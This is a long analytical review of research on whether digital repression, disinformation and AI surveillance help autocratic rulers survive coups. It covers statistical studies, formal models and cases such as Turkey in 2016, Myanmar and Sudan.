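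The article relies on simpler comparisons. Of 91 autocracies that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had higher average levels of digital repression in a pooled comparison without controls. The article also notes that the typical autocracy lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. But before most of these tools existed, the Cold War had ended, coups had become rarer, and some of the longest-lived regimes, such as China's and Cuba's, had already ruled for decades.

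The article reports that 19 regimes lost power through elections and ten through protests, while the working paper describes the two as equally common.

In the article, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argue that digital tools let leaders monitor officials. They also argue that precise targeting reduces the need for indiscriminate repression, which can provoke members of the elite to defect. Both arguments are plausible, but neither the article nor the working paper tests them against data on defections or coups.

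### Disinformation and the survival of the ruler

Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, come closer to the question of coups. Using data on 81 autocracies from 2000 to 2014, they find that rulers whose regimes used online disinformation more actively were more likely to stay in power. They argue that disinformation helps rulers justify purges, and that it deters and silences their opponents within the elite.

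Their explanatory variable differs from that of Frantz and colleagues, whose six items include no measure of disinformation. A government could spread a lot of disinformation while blocking very few websites, so the two studies cannot confirm or refute each other.

The outcome also differs, since it is the survival of an individual ruler rather than of a regime. Ruler survival is a better guide to coups because a leader-reshuffling coup ends the ruler's time in office but not necessarily the regime. However, the measure also includes many departures unrelated to coups and excludes failed coups.

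| Event | Regime collapse? | Ruler leaves office? | Coup attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania, 2005: officers overthrow the president and his regime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zimbabwe, 2017: generals remove Mugabe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Burundi, 2015: a coup fails | No | No | Yes |
| Tunisia, 2011: protesters topple Ben Ali | Yes | Yes | No |
| China, 2012: Hu Jintao hands over the party leadership | No | Yes | No |

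Some researchers exclude planned handovers and natural deaths, but their counts still combine coups with uprisings. Suppose 100 autocrats lose office, 20 to coups and 80 in other ways. If disinformation prevented a quarter of the other departures and no coups, total departures would fall from 100 to 80. A study of leader survival would find this 20 percent drop, but control over the elite would explain none of it.

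This matters more for recent decades than for the Cold War. Svolik found that insiders removed most of the autocrats who lost office unconstitutionally, but his data end in 2008 and mostly predate social media. As coups become a smaller share of all departures, leader survival becomes a less useful measure of them. A fairer test would count only removals by coup and stop following rulers once they die, retire or fall to a popular uprising. Researchers would still need to count failed coup attempts separately.

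Cause and effect could also run the other way. A ruler who has already subdued his colleagues is likely to stay in office and to control the state media, which makes it easy for him to spread disinformation. The disinformation might then contribute nothing to his survival.

The link to purges is also uncertain. Baturo and Olar, who study autocracies and especially communist politburos, distinguish dismissing members of the elite from moving them between posts. They argue that dismissals weaken the elite but also increase conflict and uncertainty inside the regime, which reduces the ruler's chances of survival. Reshuffles, in their account, make it harder for colleagues to organise while leaving them a stake in the system. If so, disinformation that makes purges easier to justify could endanger a ruler by leading him to dismiss politburo members rather than reshuffle them. Yoo and Moon's result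 suggests that the benefits of disinformation outweighed any such harm, but only if disinformation caused the longer survival they found.

### A formal model of technology and survival

Theory gives another reason to expect inconsistent results. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a contest between an autocratic government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression (stopping opponents before they can organise), while the opposition chooses how much to put into organising strikes, riots and protests. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own.

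The government stops the opposition at the outset with probability S(*r*). If it fails, the opposition brings it down with probability G(*p*). The overall chance that the government falls is therefore:

chance of downfall = [1 − S(*r*)] × G(*p*)

Each side weighs its chance of winning against the burden of its effort. Better technology, *t*, lowers that burden for both, because a phone that helps activists coordinate also helps the police find them.

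The government represses more if it expects more opposition, but the opposition makes less effort if it expects more repression. Better technology therefore always increases repression, both because it makes repression easier and because the government expects its opponents to use the same technology. It also always raises the chance that the government stops the opposition at the outset. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, since organising becomes easier but less likely to succeed.

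Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which S(*r*) = *r*, G(*p*) = *p*, and the costs are *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government does best by setting *r* = *tp*, and the opposition by setting *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Solving the two equations gives *r* = *t*²/(1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t*/(1 + *t*²), so the chance of downfall is *t*/(1 + *t*²)². The table applies these formulas to five levels of technology (*t*), in arbitrary units.

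| Technology (*t*) | Government stops the opposition at the outset | An organised opposition would win | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |

As the level of technology, *t*, increases, the government's risk of downfall rises, peaks when *t* is about 0.58, and then falls, while repression rises throughout. More repression therefore goes with a higher risk of downfall at low levels of technology and a lower risk at high levels. A researcher who fitted a single straight line to countries on both sides of the peak could find an effect close to zero even though technology mattered a great deal in all of them.

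The near-zero within-country estimate is therefore consistent with the model but does not confirm it, because many other explanations fit equally well. The protest results of Frantz and colleagues more directly support the model's firmest prediction, that fewer organised opposition movements will emerge as technology improves.

The peak disappears if technology helps only the government. The chance of downfall is then 1/(1 + *t*)², which falls steadily as *t* rises. Dragu and Lupu suggest that governments that can choose which technologies to allow, such as China's and Russia's, may be closer to this case. If technology helps only the opposition, the government still represses more, and it would prefer to block the technology.

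*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, a later article by Dragu and Lupu for general readers, uses Egypt as an example. Hosni Mubarak's government was not very effective at digital surveillance before protests brought it down in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government learned from this and has faced no comparable movement. But Sisi himself came to power in 2013 as head of the army, by removing the president who had appointed him. The model cannot represent this kind of coup because it treats the government as a single player, without separate generals or ministers.

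If the model were extended to coups by treating the opposition as a group of plotters, coup risk would fall steadily as surveillance improved, provided the ruler controlled the surveillance. The version in which technology helps only the government would fit best, because a few officers who can meet in person gain little from social media. If the plotters run the surveillance system, they partly control the government's effort *r*, and the result no longer follows.

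### Newer studies, and the missing outcome

As of December 2026, no published cross-national study appears to test whether digital repression makes coup attempts more or less likely. Newer studies examine other outcomes. *Disinformation and Regime Survival* (2024) has the broadest coverage, with 148 countries from 2000 to 2022, but it again measures regime survival. *Online government disinformation, censorship, and civil conflict in authoritarian regimes* (2025) examines civil conflict. Clarke and Johnson (2026), in *Factors that influence a country to exercise its capacity for digital repression*, treat digital repression itself as the outcome.

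The way researchers define the subject may be part of the reason. *Digital Authoritarianism* (Gohdes, Koh and Schumann 2025) lists three aims of the practice: increasing popular support for the ruler, weakening existing opposition and preventing future opposition. It does not list controlling the elite as a separate aim. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova 2026) distinguishes managing the elite, which requires credible information about its members' intentions, from managing the public, which requires knowing what people want and resent.

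The nearest work in progress is *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, a conference paper on AI surveillance and power-sharing among elites that Martínez Pérez (2026) presented in April. Power-sharing is a different outcome from coups, however. A basic study of coup attempts would be easy to start because the coup lists and V-Dem ratings are public, but it would have few attempts to analyze.

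## Whether fewer protests also mean fewer coups

Digital tools probably reduce protest, and protest probably makes coups more likely. Separate studies have measured these two effects, and multiplying their estimates gives only a small reduction in coup risk. The calculation also leaves out several ways in which less protest could put a ruler in more danger.

### Digital tools and protest

The most direct estimate comes from Frantz and colleagues, who found that a one-unit rise in digital repression lowers the yearly chance of protest by four to six percentage points. In *Modelling temporal dynamics*, Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023) studied 151 countries from 1990 to 2020 to test whether internet access causes protest. Up to 2010, autocracies had more protests as more of their people went online, but this effect disappeared between 2011 and 2020. They argue that the internet first spread faster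 than governments could control it, and that governments caught up after the Arab Spring and similar shocks, such as the Moscow protests of 2011–12.

The rest of their evidence fits this explanation less well. Censorship made little difference to the effect of internet access on protest, perhaps because activists can get around blocked websites. Mobile phone subscriptions were still associated with slightly more protest in autocracies after 2010. Kuznetsova and Tolbert suggest that governments now rely more on disinformation than on censorship, but they do not test this. It is also possible that the people most likely to protest were already online by 2011, so that later users added little to protest. The study measures access rather than repression, so it is only indirect evidence that digital repression works.

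Evidence on older methods of surveillance is stronger. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) examined 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010. Having a secret police agency reduced protest by 0.27 on a scale that combines eight protest datasets, which is more than protest fell in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994. The estimate comes from comparing each country with itself over time, and it becomes less precise when the comparison is limited to years under the same regime.

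Choulis and colleagues argue that secret police identify organisers before they can act and make everyone else afraid to join them. They also cite evidence of a backlash in communist Poland, where communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to protest, and in East Germany, where political imprisonment provoked protests. It is unclear how far their result applies to software, because secret police arrest and torture people as well as watch them. Secret police may also affect coups directly, by watching military officers.

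### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

The best evidence on AI itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition systems. Their data are quarterly and broken down by prefecture, a level of local government below the province.

The paper first shows that police buy AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rise by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because prefectures with a lot of AI also tend to have a lot of unrest, and a simple comparison could suggest that AI causes unrest.

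Beraja and colleagues get around this problem with the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police department controls. From 18 weather variables, an algorithm selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder featured in the strongest predictors. They then asked whether the same unrest-prone weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

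unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI)

All three quantities are in standard deviations, and AI means all the AI the local police had bought up to the previous quarter. The estimate of *b* is 0.92, so in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, a one-unit worsening of the weather raises unrest by 0.92. The estimate of *c* is −0.23, so in a prefecture with one unit more AI, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect.

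Several checks support this result. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not reduce unrest, so well-run prefectures buying more technology probably does not explain the result. Past unrest did not change the effect of the weather, and controlling for police recruitment made almost no difference.

But only the weather is random in this design. Police chose how much AI to buy, and they may have changed other tactics at the same time. The basic estimate also falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level, although it reaches that level when the model controls for population. In average weather, prefectures with more AI and more cameras had somewhat more unrest, perhaps because police had installed them in the most troubled places, and this complicates the result for the two together.

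The study has limited relevance to coups. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Most episodes were local disputes, from which a general in Beijing would learn little about whether his colleagues were ready to move against Xi. China had no known coup attempt in these years, so its data cannot show whether less unrest meant less danger from the elite. Beraja and colleagues caution that their findings do not mean China's stability rests mainly on AI.

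### Why a crowd helps plotters

A general who would lose four times as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one should join a plot only if he thinks its chance of success is above 80 percent, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. That chance depends mostly on how many of his colleagues join, and they are making the same calculation about him. So the generals might all privately want the ruler gone and still not act.

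A large demonstration helps solve this problem because every member of the elite sees it and knows that the others have seen it too. With only private evidence that the ruler is unpopular, the general cannot be sure that anyone else has it. This is the central argument of *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'état* (Casper and Tyson 2014). In the paper's model, protest combines what many citizens know about the ruler into one public signal. Elites "overreact" to this signal, giving it more weight than its accuracy justifies, because they can use it to coordinate.

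The argument depends on people being able to see the protest. Gerling (2017) reports in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* that Casper and Tyson's data show a stronger link between protest and coups where the media are freer. Gerling also describes a different motive, from a model by Gilli and Li. Members of the elite who fear a revolution may remove the ruler to calm the public and save their own positions. Such a leader-reshuffling coup would require no sympathy for the protesters.

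### How much protest raises coup risk

Where and how people protest appears to matter a great deal. Johnson and Thyne, in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, argue that protests send the clearest signal when they are nonviolent or close to the capital. Their data cover 403 coup attempts in 150 countries between 1951 and 2005. Peace Science Digest's *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups* gives their main estimates:

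- a protest near the capital raises the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250 percent, while one elsewhere raises it only slightly
- a nonviolent protest raises it by nearly 75 percent
- a violent protest raises it by 13 percent

These are relative increases in a small risk. If the risk of a coup in a quiet year is 2 percent, a 250 percent increase brings it to 7 percent, so a coup remains unlikely.

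Coups may cause some of the protests in this association, because people also protest against coups. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, looked at the ten weeks before and after each coup attempt between 1990 and 2017. Strikes were concentrated before the attempts, but demonstrations often came afterwards. In yearly data, a demonstration against a coup could easily look like one of its causes. Johnson and Thyne reduce this problem by using monthly data.

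Gläßel and colleagues also found a different pattern in countries fighting an insurgency, where only strikes raised the risk of a coup. The estimated risk rose from 6.7 percent in a year without strikes to 46 percent in a year with five, although the margin of error on the second figure runs from 13 to 81 percent. They argue that soldiers see strikes as a sign that the rebels are winning over the population, while business owners want the strikes ended. Before Argentina's 1976 coup, which overthrew an elected government, officers and business leaders met regularly in the offices of a Citroën director. Those officers were acting against the strikers, so a coup that follows protest need not be an attempt to meet the protesters' demands.

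A weak government may attract both protests and coups, in which case preventing the protests would leave the real cause of the coups in place. Gerling addresses this by using drought as a source of chance variation in urban protest in 39 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. Drought raises food prices, which brings people in cities onto the streets. In West Africa, a drought raised the yearly risk of a coup attempt by about 5.5 percentage points through its effect on urban protest. This roughly doubled the risk, which averaged 5.6 percent in the sample.

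The design works only if drought affects coups solely through protest. That assumption is doubtful if soldiers or their families are also short of food, though a statistical test found no sign of a problem. The result also depends heavily on West Africa, because drought had much less effect on protest in the other regions.

Gerling also finds that protest was significantly linked to coups in military regimes but not in civilian ones, where a ruling party may help to keep rivals in line. However, the difference between the two estimates is not itself significant, so this is only weak evidence that party-based regimes are safer. Protest also raised the number of failed coup attempts but had no measurable effect on the number of successful ones, as one would expect if plotters overreact to protest and overestimate the ruler's weakness. Rulers who prevent protests may therefore be preventing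 mostly coup attempts that they would have survived.

### Harsh repression of protest

The studies disagree about what happens when a government uses force against protesters. One analysis of 253 coup attempts, covering 198 autocratic regimes between 1949 and 2007, concludes that once citizens have formed an organised campaign, repression can only weaken the ruler's position. Violence against the campaign reveals his weakness and so creates a second conflict, inside the regime.

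Davenport, Rezaee Daryakenari and Wood reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tenure through Tyranny?*, which covers 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. According to Inkstick Media's summary, rulers who repress less than a challenge would normally call for are vulnerable to a coup because the army loses confidence in them. Those who repress far more than that avert the coup but risk a revolution.

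The two findings may be compatible, since they use different comparisons. The first concerns violence against organised campaigns, which are serious threats by definition. The second concerns whether the response to a challenge is stronger or weaker than usual for its size, and it includes much smaller challenges. A ruler facing a mass campaign might be in danger whatever he does, but in more danger if his generals think he has lost his nerve.

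The army can decide how a protest movement ends. In Sudan in April 2019, after months of protest, the army removed President Omar al-Bashir and formed a military council under his defence minister. Neu (2021) points out that an army can also disobey quietly, tell the ruler to resign or join the opposition. Most research does not distinguish these choices from a coup, so it cannot explain why some armies seize power and others only abandon the ruler.

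For coup risk, it matters whether digital repression prevents a protest campaign or responds to one. Surveillance that stops people organising spares the ruler from having to order soldiers to fire on a crowd. But officers could read an internet shutdown during a mass protest as a sign of panic.

### Multiplying the two effects

The size of the whole effect depends on two numbers:

fall in coup risk = fall in the chance of a protest year × extra coup risk in a protest year

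The table below uses five percentage points as the first number, which is the middle of Frantz and colleagues' range. The first three rows calculate the extra coup risk by applying Johnson and Thyne's percentages to an assumed risk of 2 percent in a quiet year. They treat the increase as lasting all year, which is generous because the original estimates are monthly. The last row uses Gerling's estimate for a drought in West Africa.

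| Type of protest | Extra coup risk in a protest year | Fall in yearly coup risk | Country-years per coup attempt prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 0.26 points | 0.013 points | about 7,700 |
| Nonviolent | 1.5 points | 0.075 points | about 1,300 |
| Near the capital | 5 points | 0.25 points | 400 |
| Caused by drought, West Africa | 5.5 points | 0.27 points | about 360 |

Even in the last row, a ruler would have to keep up the extra repression for about 360 years to prevent one coup attempt. The table also assumes a one-unit rise in digital repression. Using the typical change within one regime instead, which is worth two points at most, would reduce every figure in the third column by more than half.

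The estimates for protests near the capital and for West Africa both imply a cut of about 5 percent in a ruler's total coup risk. Better estimates of how protests affect coups could not raise this figure much. Protests occurred in 58 percent of the country-years that Frantz and colleagues studied. Even if coups happened only in years with protests, reducing the share of those years from 58 to 53 percent would cut coup risk by 5/58, or about 9 percent.

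A 5 percent cut in coup risk would be impossible to detect. To have a good chance of finding it, a researcher would need about 12,000 coup attempts, roughly 25 times as many as the world has had since 1950.

Much more powerful tools would change the result. If AI surveillance halved the share of years with protests, from 58 to 29 percent, coup risk would fall by about 15 percent using the estimate for nonviolent protest, or 30 percent using the estimate for protest near the capital. The Chinese study found that AI weakened the effect of weather on local unrest, which does not show that AI can keep a whole country free of protests for a year.

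### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every year with a protest alike, whether fifty people gathered once or half a million occupied the capital. Large protests probably account for most of the extra coup risk. Suppose that 3 percent of years bring a mass protest that raises coup risk by 30 points. Tools that halved the number of such years would lower the yearly coup risk by 0.45 points, a larger reduction than any in the table, even if they had no effect on small protests. Digital repression could have this effect, since Frantz and colleagues found that it reduces the number of protests as well as the chance of having any, but they did not measure the size of the crowds.

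The two effects may also depend on each other. Where protest is routine, the elite learn very little from one more demonstration. If insiders see a 20 percent chance that the ruler is weak, and protests occur in 70 percent of years under a weak ruler and 55 percent under a strong one, seeing a protest should raise their estimate only to 24 percent. If digital repression cut those rates to 20 and 2 percent, seeing a protest should raise it to 71 percent. Each protest would then be far more dangerous to the ruler, though protests would be much rarer. Casper and Tyson's finding on media freedom suggests the opposite tendency, since a government that can hide a protest also weakens it as a signal. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on whether the crowd is too big to hide.

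A government that prevents protests also loses a source of warning. Beraja and colleagues cite Peter Lorentzen's argument that reports of local unrest help China's central government learn what local officials are doing. Without this information, a ruler may not notice that a policy is failing, or that his security chiefs are exaggerating their success, until his colleagues have lost patience. Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hire fewer officers in the year after they buy AI, and that a larger share of the recruits work at desks. If a large crowd does form, a government with fewer police on the street may have to call in the army sooner, which would give the generals more power over whether the ruler stays in office.

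The public can protect a ruler from his own elite. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2021) models a country in which informed citizens may protest against a bad ruler but may also protest to restore a good one after a palace coup. Plotters therefore have to consider whether the public will resist them. In Turkey in July 2016, for instance, crowds came out against the soldiers trying to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the coup failed. A ruler who makes it almost impossible for people to gather also removes this obstacle to a coup.

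## Control of public information and the two kinds of coup

A few plotters can start a coup, but whether it succeeds depends largely on soldiers who had no part in the plan. They have to choose a side within hours, often without knowing what other soldiers are doing. A ruler who controls what they see and hear may be able to defeat or discourage a coup without monitoring them individually. The evidence for this is fairly good for regime-change coups but mixed for leader-reshuffling coups, the kind a party leader has most reason to fear from his colleagues.

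### A coup as a coordination game

The political scientist Naunihal Singh gives the leading account of how soldiers choose sides in a coup in his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed every attempt worldwide from 1950 to 2000, according to his explanation in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016).

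*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, describes two older views that Singh rejects. The first treats a coup as a battle that the more competent side wins. But both sides belong to the same nation and want to avoid a civil war, so a side usually surrenders or flees when events turn against it. The second treats a coup as an election among officers. However, most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little influence on whom they supported. They joined the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

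Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose a coup succeeds if more than half of 100 unit commanders support it, and any commander who backs the losing side goes to prison. Each commander should then back the side he thinks is more likely to win. The coup succeeds if they all expect the others to support it and fails if they all expect the others to stay loyal, even if their opinions of the ruler are the same in both cases.

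Plotters therefore need to make success look certain. In Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh argues that this takes a public broadcast, because an officer who hears one knows the rest of the army has heard it at the same time. A social media post spreads too slowly, and an officer who sees it cannot tell which colleagues have seen it too. Following the plotters' account could also bring him to the attention of military intelligence.

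What plotters announce also matters. The Kellogg Institute quotes Singh's advice that plotters should never ask for support but should say "We've already won." In Libya in 1969, according to Eschenauer-Engler, the plotters announced on the radio that the armed forces had taken control, although only a group of junior officers had. Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, was less convincing in 2019, when he called for an uprising in an online video with a few low-ranking soldiers behind him. Singh says in GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that standing beside generals would have had a very different effect. A general's claim to speak for the army is easier to believe, which also helps explain why elite officers succeed so much more often than combat officers.

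Orbach finds the theory useful but thinks Singh overstates it. Seven of the book's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and its data start in 1950. In February 1936, rebel officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed to be shifting to their side. Then the emperor, whom soldiers considered divine, ordered the army to put down the coup, and the rebels lost their support. A ruler with that much authority may be able to settle everyone's expectations himself, as long as his orders reach the troops.

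### What censorship does to each kind of coup

Singh suspected that a government's control of the media affects whether coups succeed, but he lacked the data to test it. Eschenauer-Engler examined 213 military coup attempts in autocracies between 1965 and 2010, of which 103 succeeded. Her main measure is V-Dem's rating of how hard each government tried to censor print and broadcast media in the previous year.

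Plotters tend to act when they think they will probably succeed, so coup attempts are not a random sample of the coups that soldiers might have tried. Her statistical model accounts for this by estimating together whether an attempt takes place and, if so, whether it succeeds. It controls for income, electoral democracy, protest, the Cold War, military rule and spending per soldier.

Overall, more censorship was associated with fewer coup attempts and a lower chance of success. This pattern was clear for regime-change coups, but censorship had no consistent link with attempts at leader-reshuffling coups and no significant link with their success.

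Eschenauer-Engler then repeated the analysis with two other V-Dem measures, which rate how biased the media are against the opposition and how rarely they criticise the government. The table converts her estimates into yearly risks for a country that starts at the average risk and then sees media control rise by one standard deviation.

| Measure of media control | Regime-change attempts (average 3.6 percent) | Leader-reshuffling attempts (average 2.5 percent) |
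|---|---|---|
| Censorship | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent (not significant) |
| Bias against the opposition | 2.4 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Lack of criticism | 2.3 percent | 1.4 percent |

With the alternative measures, tighter media control is associated with fewer coup attempts of both kinds. Even with the censorship measure, the difference between the two kinds is less certain than it looks. If the two estimates are treated as independent, their difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These results therefore don't justify concluding that media control is unrelated to whether insiders attempt a coup.

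The two kinds of coup differ more clearly in their chances of success. Censorship and bias are both associated with a lower chance of success for regime-change coups, but lack of criticism is not. None of the three measures is significantly associated with the success of leader-reshuffling coups. For censorship, the difference between the two kinds is about 2.6 times its standard error.

Tight press control can hide failed coups, which may explain some of the fall in recorded attempts. Hiding failures would also raise the success rate among recorded coups. Eschenauer-Engler found a lower one, so hidden failures cannot explain her result and may have made it look weaker than it is.

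A more serious weakness is that her estimates are pooled across countries, so they could reflect lasting differences between them, such as how loyal the army is. Her controls account for some of these differences, and the results hold when she adds the size of the army and the number of rival security forces. But she doesn't test whether coup risk within a country changes when it tightens its censorship.

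A media monopoly could still help plotters who manage to capture it. In Congo in 1970, rebel soldiers seized a radio station and announced the overthrow of President Marien Ngouabi. Ngouabi reportedly led the troops who recaptured it, and the station then broadcast his victory. Eschenauer-Engler's results suggest that tight control usually helps the ruler more. But she measures how much governments censor, and a government can heavily censor private newspapers without owning any stations, so the effect of a true monopoly is still unknown.

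### Why insiders depend less on the news

A defence minister who wants to replace the ruler can privately sound out a few colleagues, whose views newspapers would not have reported anyway. Once the coup begins, he can issue orders through the normal chain of command. A captain who wants to overthrow the regime has to rely on public information and then persuade officers he has never met to follow him.

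This difference is especially important in a single-party autocracy, where the people best placed to remove the leader already sit with him in the politburo or central committee, so censorship does not stop them from talking to each other. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 through party meetings and did not need to win over undecided soldiers by radio.

Insiders lose this advantage if someone challenges them in public. The top Soviet officials who moved against Gorbachev in August 1991 had far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia. According to Singh's explanation, as summarised by Orbach, they lost because Yeltsin's side spread the idea that they were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them, and the plotters themselves came to doubt that soldiers would obey. They called off an attack on the Russian parliament at the last moment,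 and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

In Germany in July 1944, for example, the ruler won such a contest. Officers plotting against Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them but failed to capture the radio stations. After the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of the plot's supporters began to desert. A party leader's control of public information may therefore do little to prevent a conspiracy among his colleagues but still help him survive one he learns of in time to fight.

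### Turkey in 2016 and the effect of social media

Eschenauer-Engler's data end in 2010, before social media had spread to most autocracies. The best-known test of Singh's theory since then is the failed coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016. The plotters occupied a major television station and broadcast their takeover, which should have helped them under his theory. President Erdoğan then appeared on another channel, CNN Türk, by mobile phone video call and urged people to gather in squares and at airports. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup.

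The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* cites Turkey among several coups that failed even though the plotters controlled the national broadcaster. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast is no longer enough in a modern country and that Singh was wrong to dismiss street protests. Singh explains in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that governments once had a monopoly on broadcasting, but plotters now have to deal with cable and satellite channels too. The soldiers in Turkey shut down CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken.

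Turkey is weaker evidence for the power of social media than it seems, because Erdoğan's call reached the country through a television channel. It does suggest that the ruler has an easier task than the plotters, who have to convince the army that they control everything. The ruler can disprove that by showing that he is alive and free.

Four days after the coup, Tucker (2016), in *Tweeting Turkey*, made four predictions about the effects of social media:

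- more coup attempts would fail
- successful coups would need more committed participants from the start
- plotters would learn from this and attempt fewer coups
- these effects would grow as more people used social media

Tucker's reasoning depends on timing. Suppose 20 of 100 units join a coup at once, another 40 join when they believe at least 20 have, and the last 40 join when they believe at least 60 have. If the plotters control the news for the first few hours, all 100 units may join. But if the middle group sees live video from the streets and concludes that only ten units have rebelled, the coup stops at 20.

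The coups since 2020 do not fit the first prediction, because they give no sign that coups have become harder to carry out. At least 12 of the 18 coups counted earlier succeeded, whereas about half did in the 1970s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. The higher rate could be chance, since 12 or more of 18 coups would succeed about 12 percent of the time even if each had a one-in-two chance. The count is also incomplete for failed attempts.

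The evidence for the prediction of fewer coup attempts is mixed. Attempts fell from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year in the early 2010s, but most of that decline came before social media. Nine then took place between February 2021 and February 2022. Inkstick Media's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022) lists successful coups in Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso and Myanmar, and failed attempts in Niger, Sudan and Guinea-Bissau.

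In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh attributes the pattern to coincidence among countries that were already prone to coups. Inkstick Media's summary describes these countries as poor, with recent successful coups and governments that were neither very democratic nor very authoritarian. People in poor countries also tend to use social media less, so the pattern is compatible with Tucker's fourth prediction. But it would look much the same if social media had no effect and poverty alone made coups more likely.

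Tucker also combined the second and third predictions to suggest that coups would eventually become rarer but more likely to succeed. The success rate is therefore a poor test of the theory, because either a rise or a fall would fit some version of it.

### When plotters shut down the internet

Plotters can also learn from Turkey. When Myanmar's army detained the country's elected leaders on 1 February 2021, it disrupted phone and internet services, and it blocked Facebook within days. Sudan's generals cut off mobile internet for more than three weeks when they dismissed the civilian part of a transitional government on 25 October 2021.

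In both countries the commander of the armed forces led the takeover, so the plotters had less need to win over undecided soldiers. The shutdowns made it harder for civilians to organise, but large protests still followed. Neither country had an entrenched autocrat who could have used the same controls against the army, so these cases show only that whoever controls a system for cutting off the public's communications can use it, including coup leaders.

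A shutdown can also hurt a ruler who needs to reach the public. A working phone network helped Erdoğan survive the 2016 coup attempt. If he had ordered a general shutdown in the first hour, he might have blocked his own messages as well as the plotters'.

The fighting in Niger in August 2026 shows that older media still matter. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that the state channel Télé Sahel went off air for just over an hour while soldiers blocked access to it. The state broadcaster later carried a statement from the defence minister and showed dozens of captured soldiers (AP, 2026). The government did not rely on proof that its leader, Tchiani, was safe, since his whereabouts were unclear. It had air and ground support from Russian forces, which may have mattered more than anything on television.

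### Does openness protect rulers better than censorship?

Other research seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018), in *Why do Autocrats Disclose?*, find that autocrats who publish more economic data are less likely to lose power in a coup. Their index records which of 240 economic and social statistics each government supplied to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. An increase of one standard deviation in the index is associated with a 35 to 40 percent lower risk of removal by coup. The estimate is imprecise because the main models include only 36 such removals, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 3 to 58 percent.

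Their explanation is that well-informed citizens make a coup dangerous for the elite. Citizens who know that others share their discontent are more willing to protest, and a split in the elite gives them an opportunity to do so. A coup could then bring down the whole regime, including the people who started it.

A simplified version of their model shows the trade-off. Suppose the leader takes 60 percent of the regime's income and his colleagues 40 percent, and that removing him would give them his share but double the risk of a revolution. If *p* is the risk of a revolution without a coup, the colleagues can expect:

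- (1 − *p*) × 40 if they keep the leader
- (1 − 2*p*) × 60 if they remove him

If the risk of revolution is 10 percent, the leader's colleagues would get 36 by keeping him and 48 by removing him, so they remove him. At 25 percent both choices are worth 30, and above that he is safe from them. He can therefore protect himself by publishing enough information to raise the risk to 25 percent. If a coup would triple the risk of revolution instead of doubling it, a risk of 14 percent is enough. This is why Hollyer and colleagues expect well-established leaders to publish less. They find that personalist rulers do publish less, and that leaders in their first five years publish slightly more.

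GIJN's *What Makes Governments Resistant to Coups?*, by the same three researchers, reports that more transparent democracies had fewer coups and other irregular removals of leaders, and that the most transparent quarter had none. Autocracies, by contrast, face a trade-off, because transparency helps the leader against his colleagues but exposes the regime to the public. In autocracies, an increase of one standard deviation in the transparency index is associated with a 38 to 61 percent higher risk of a transition to democracy.

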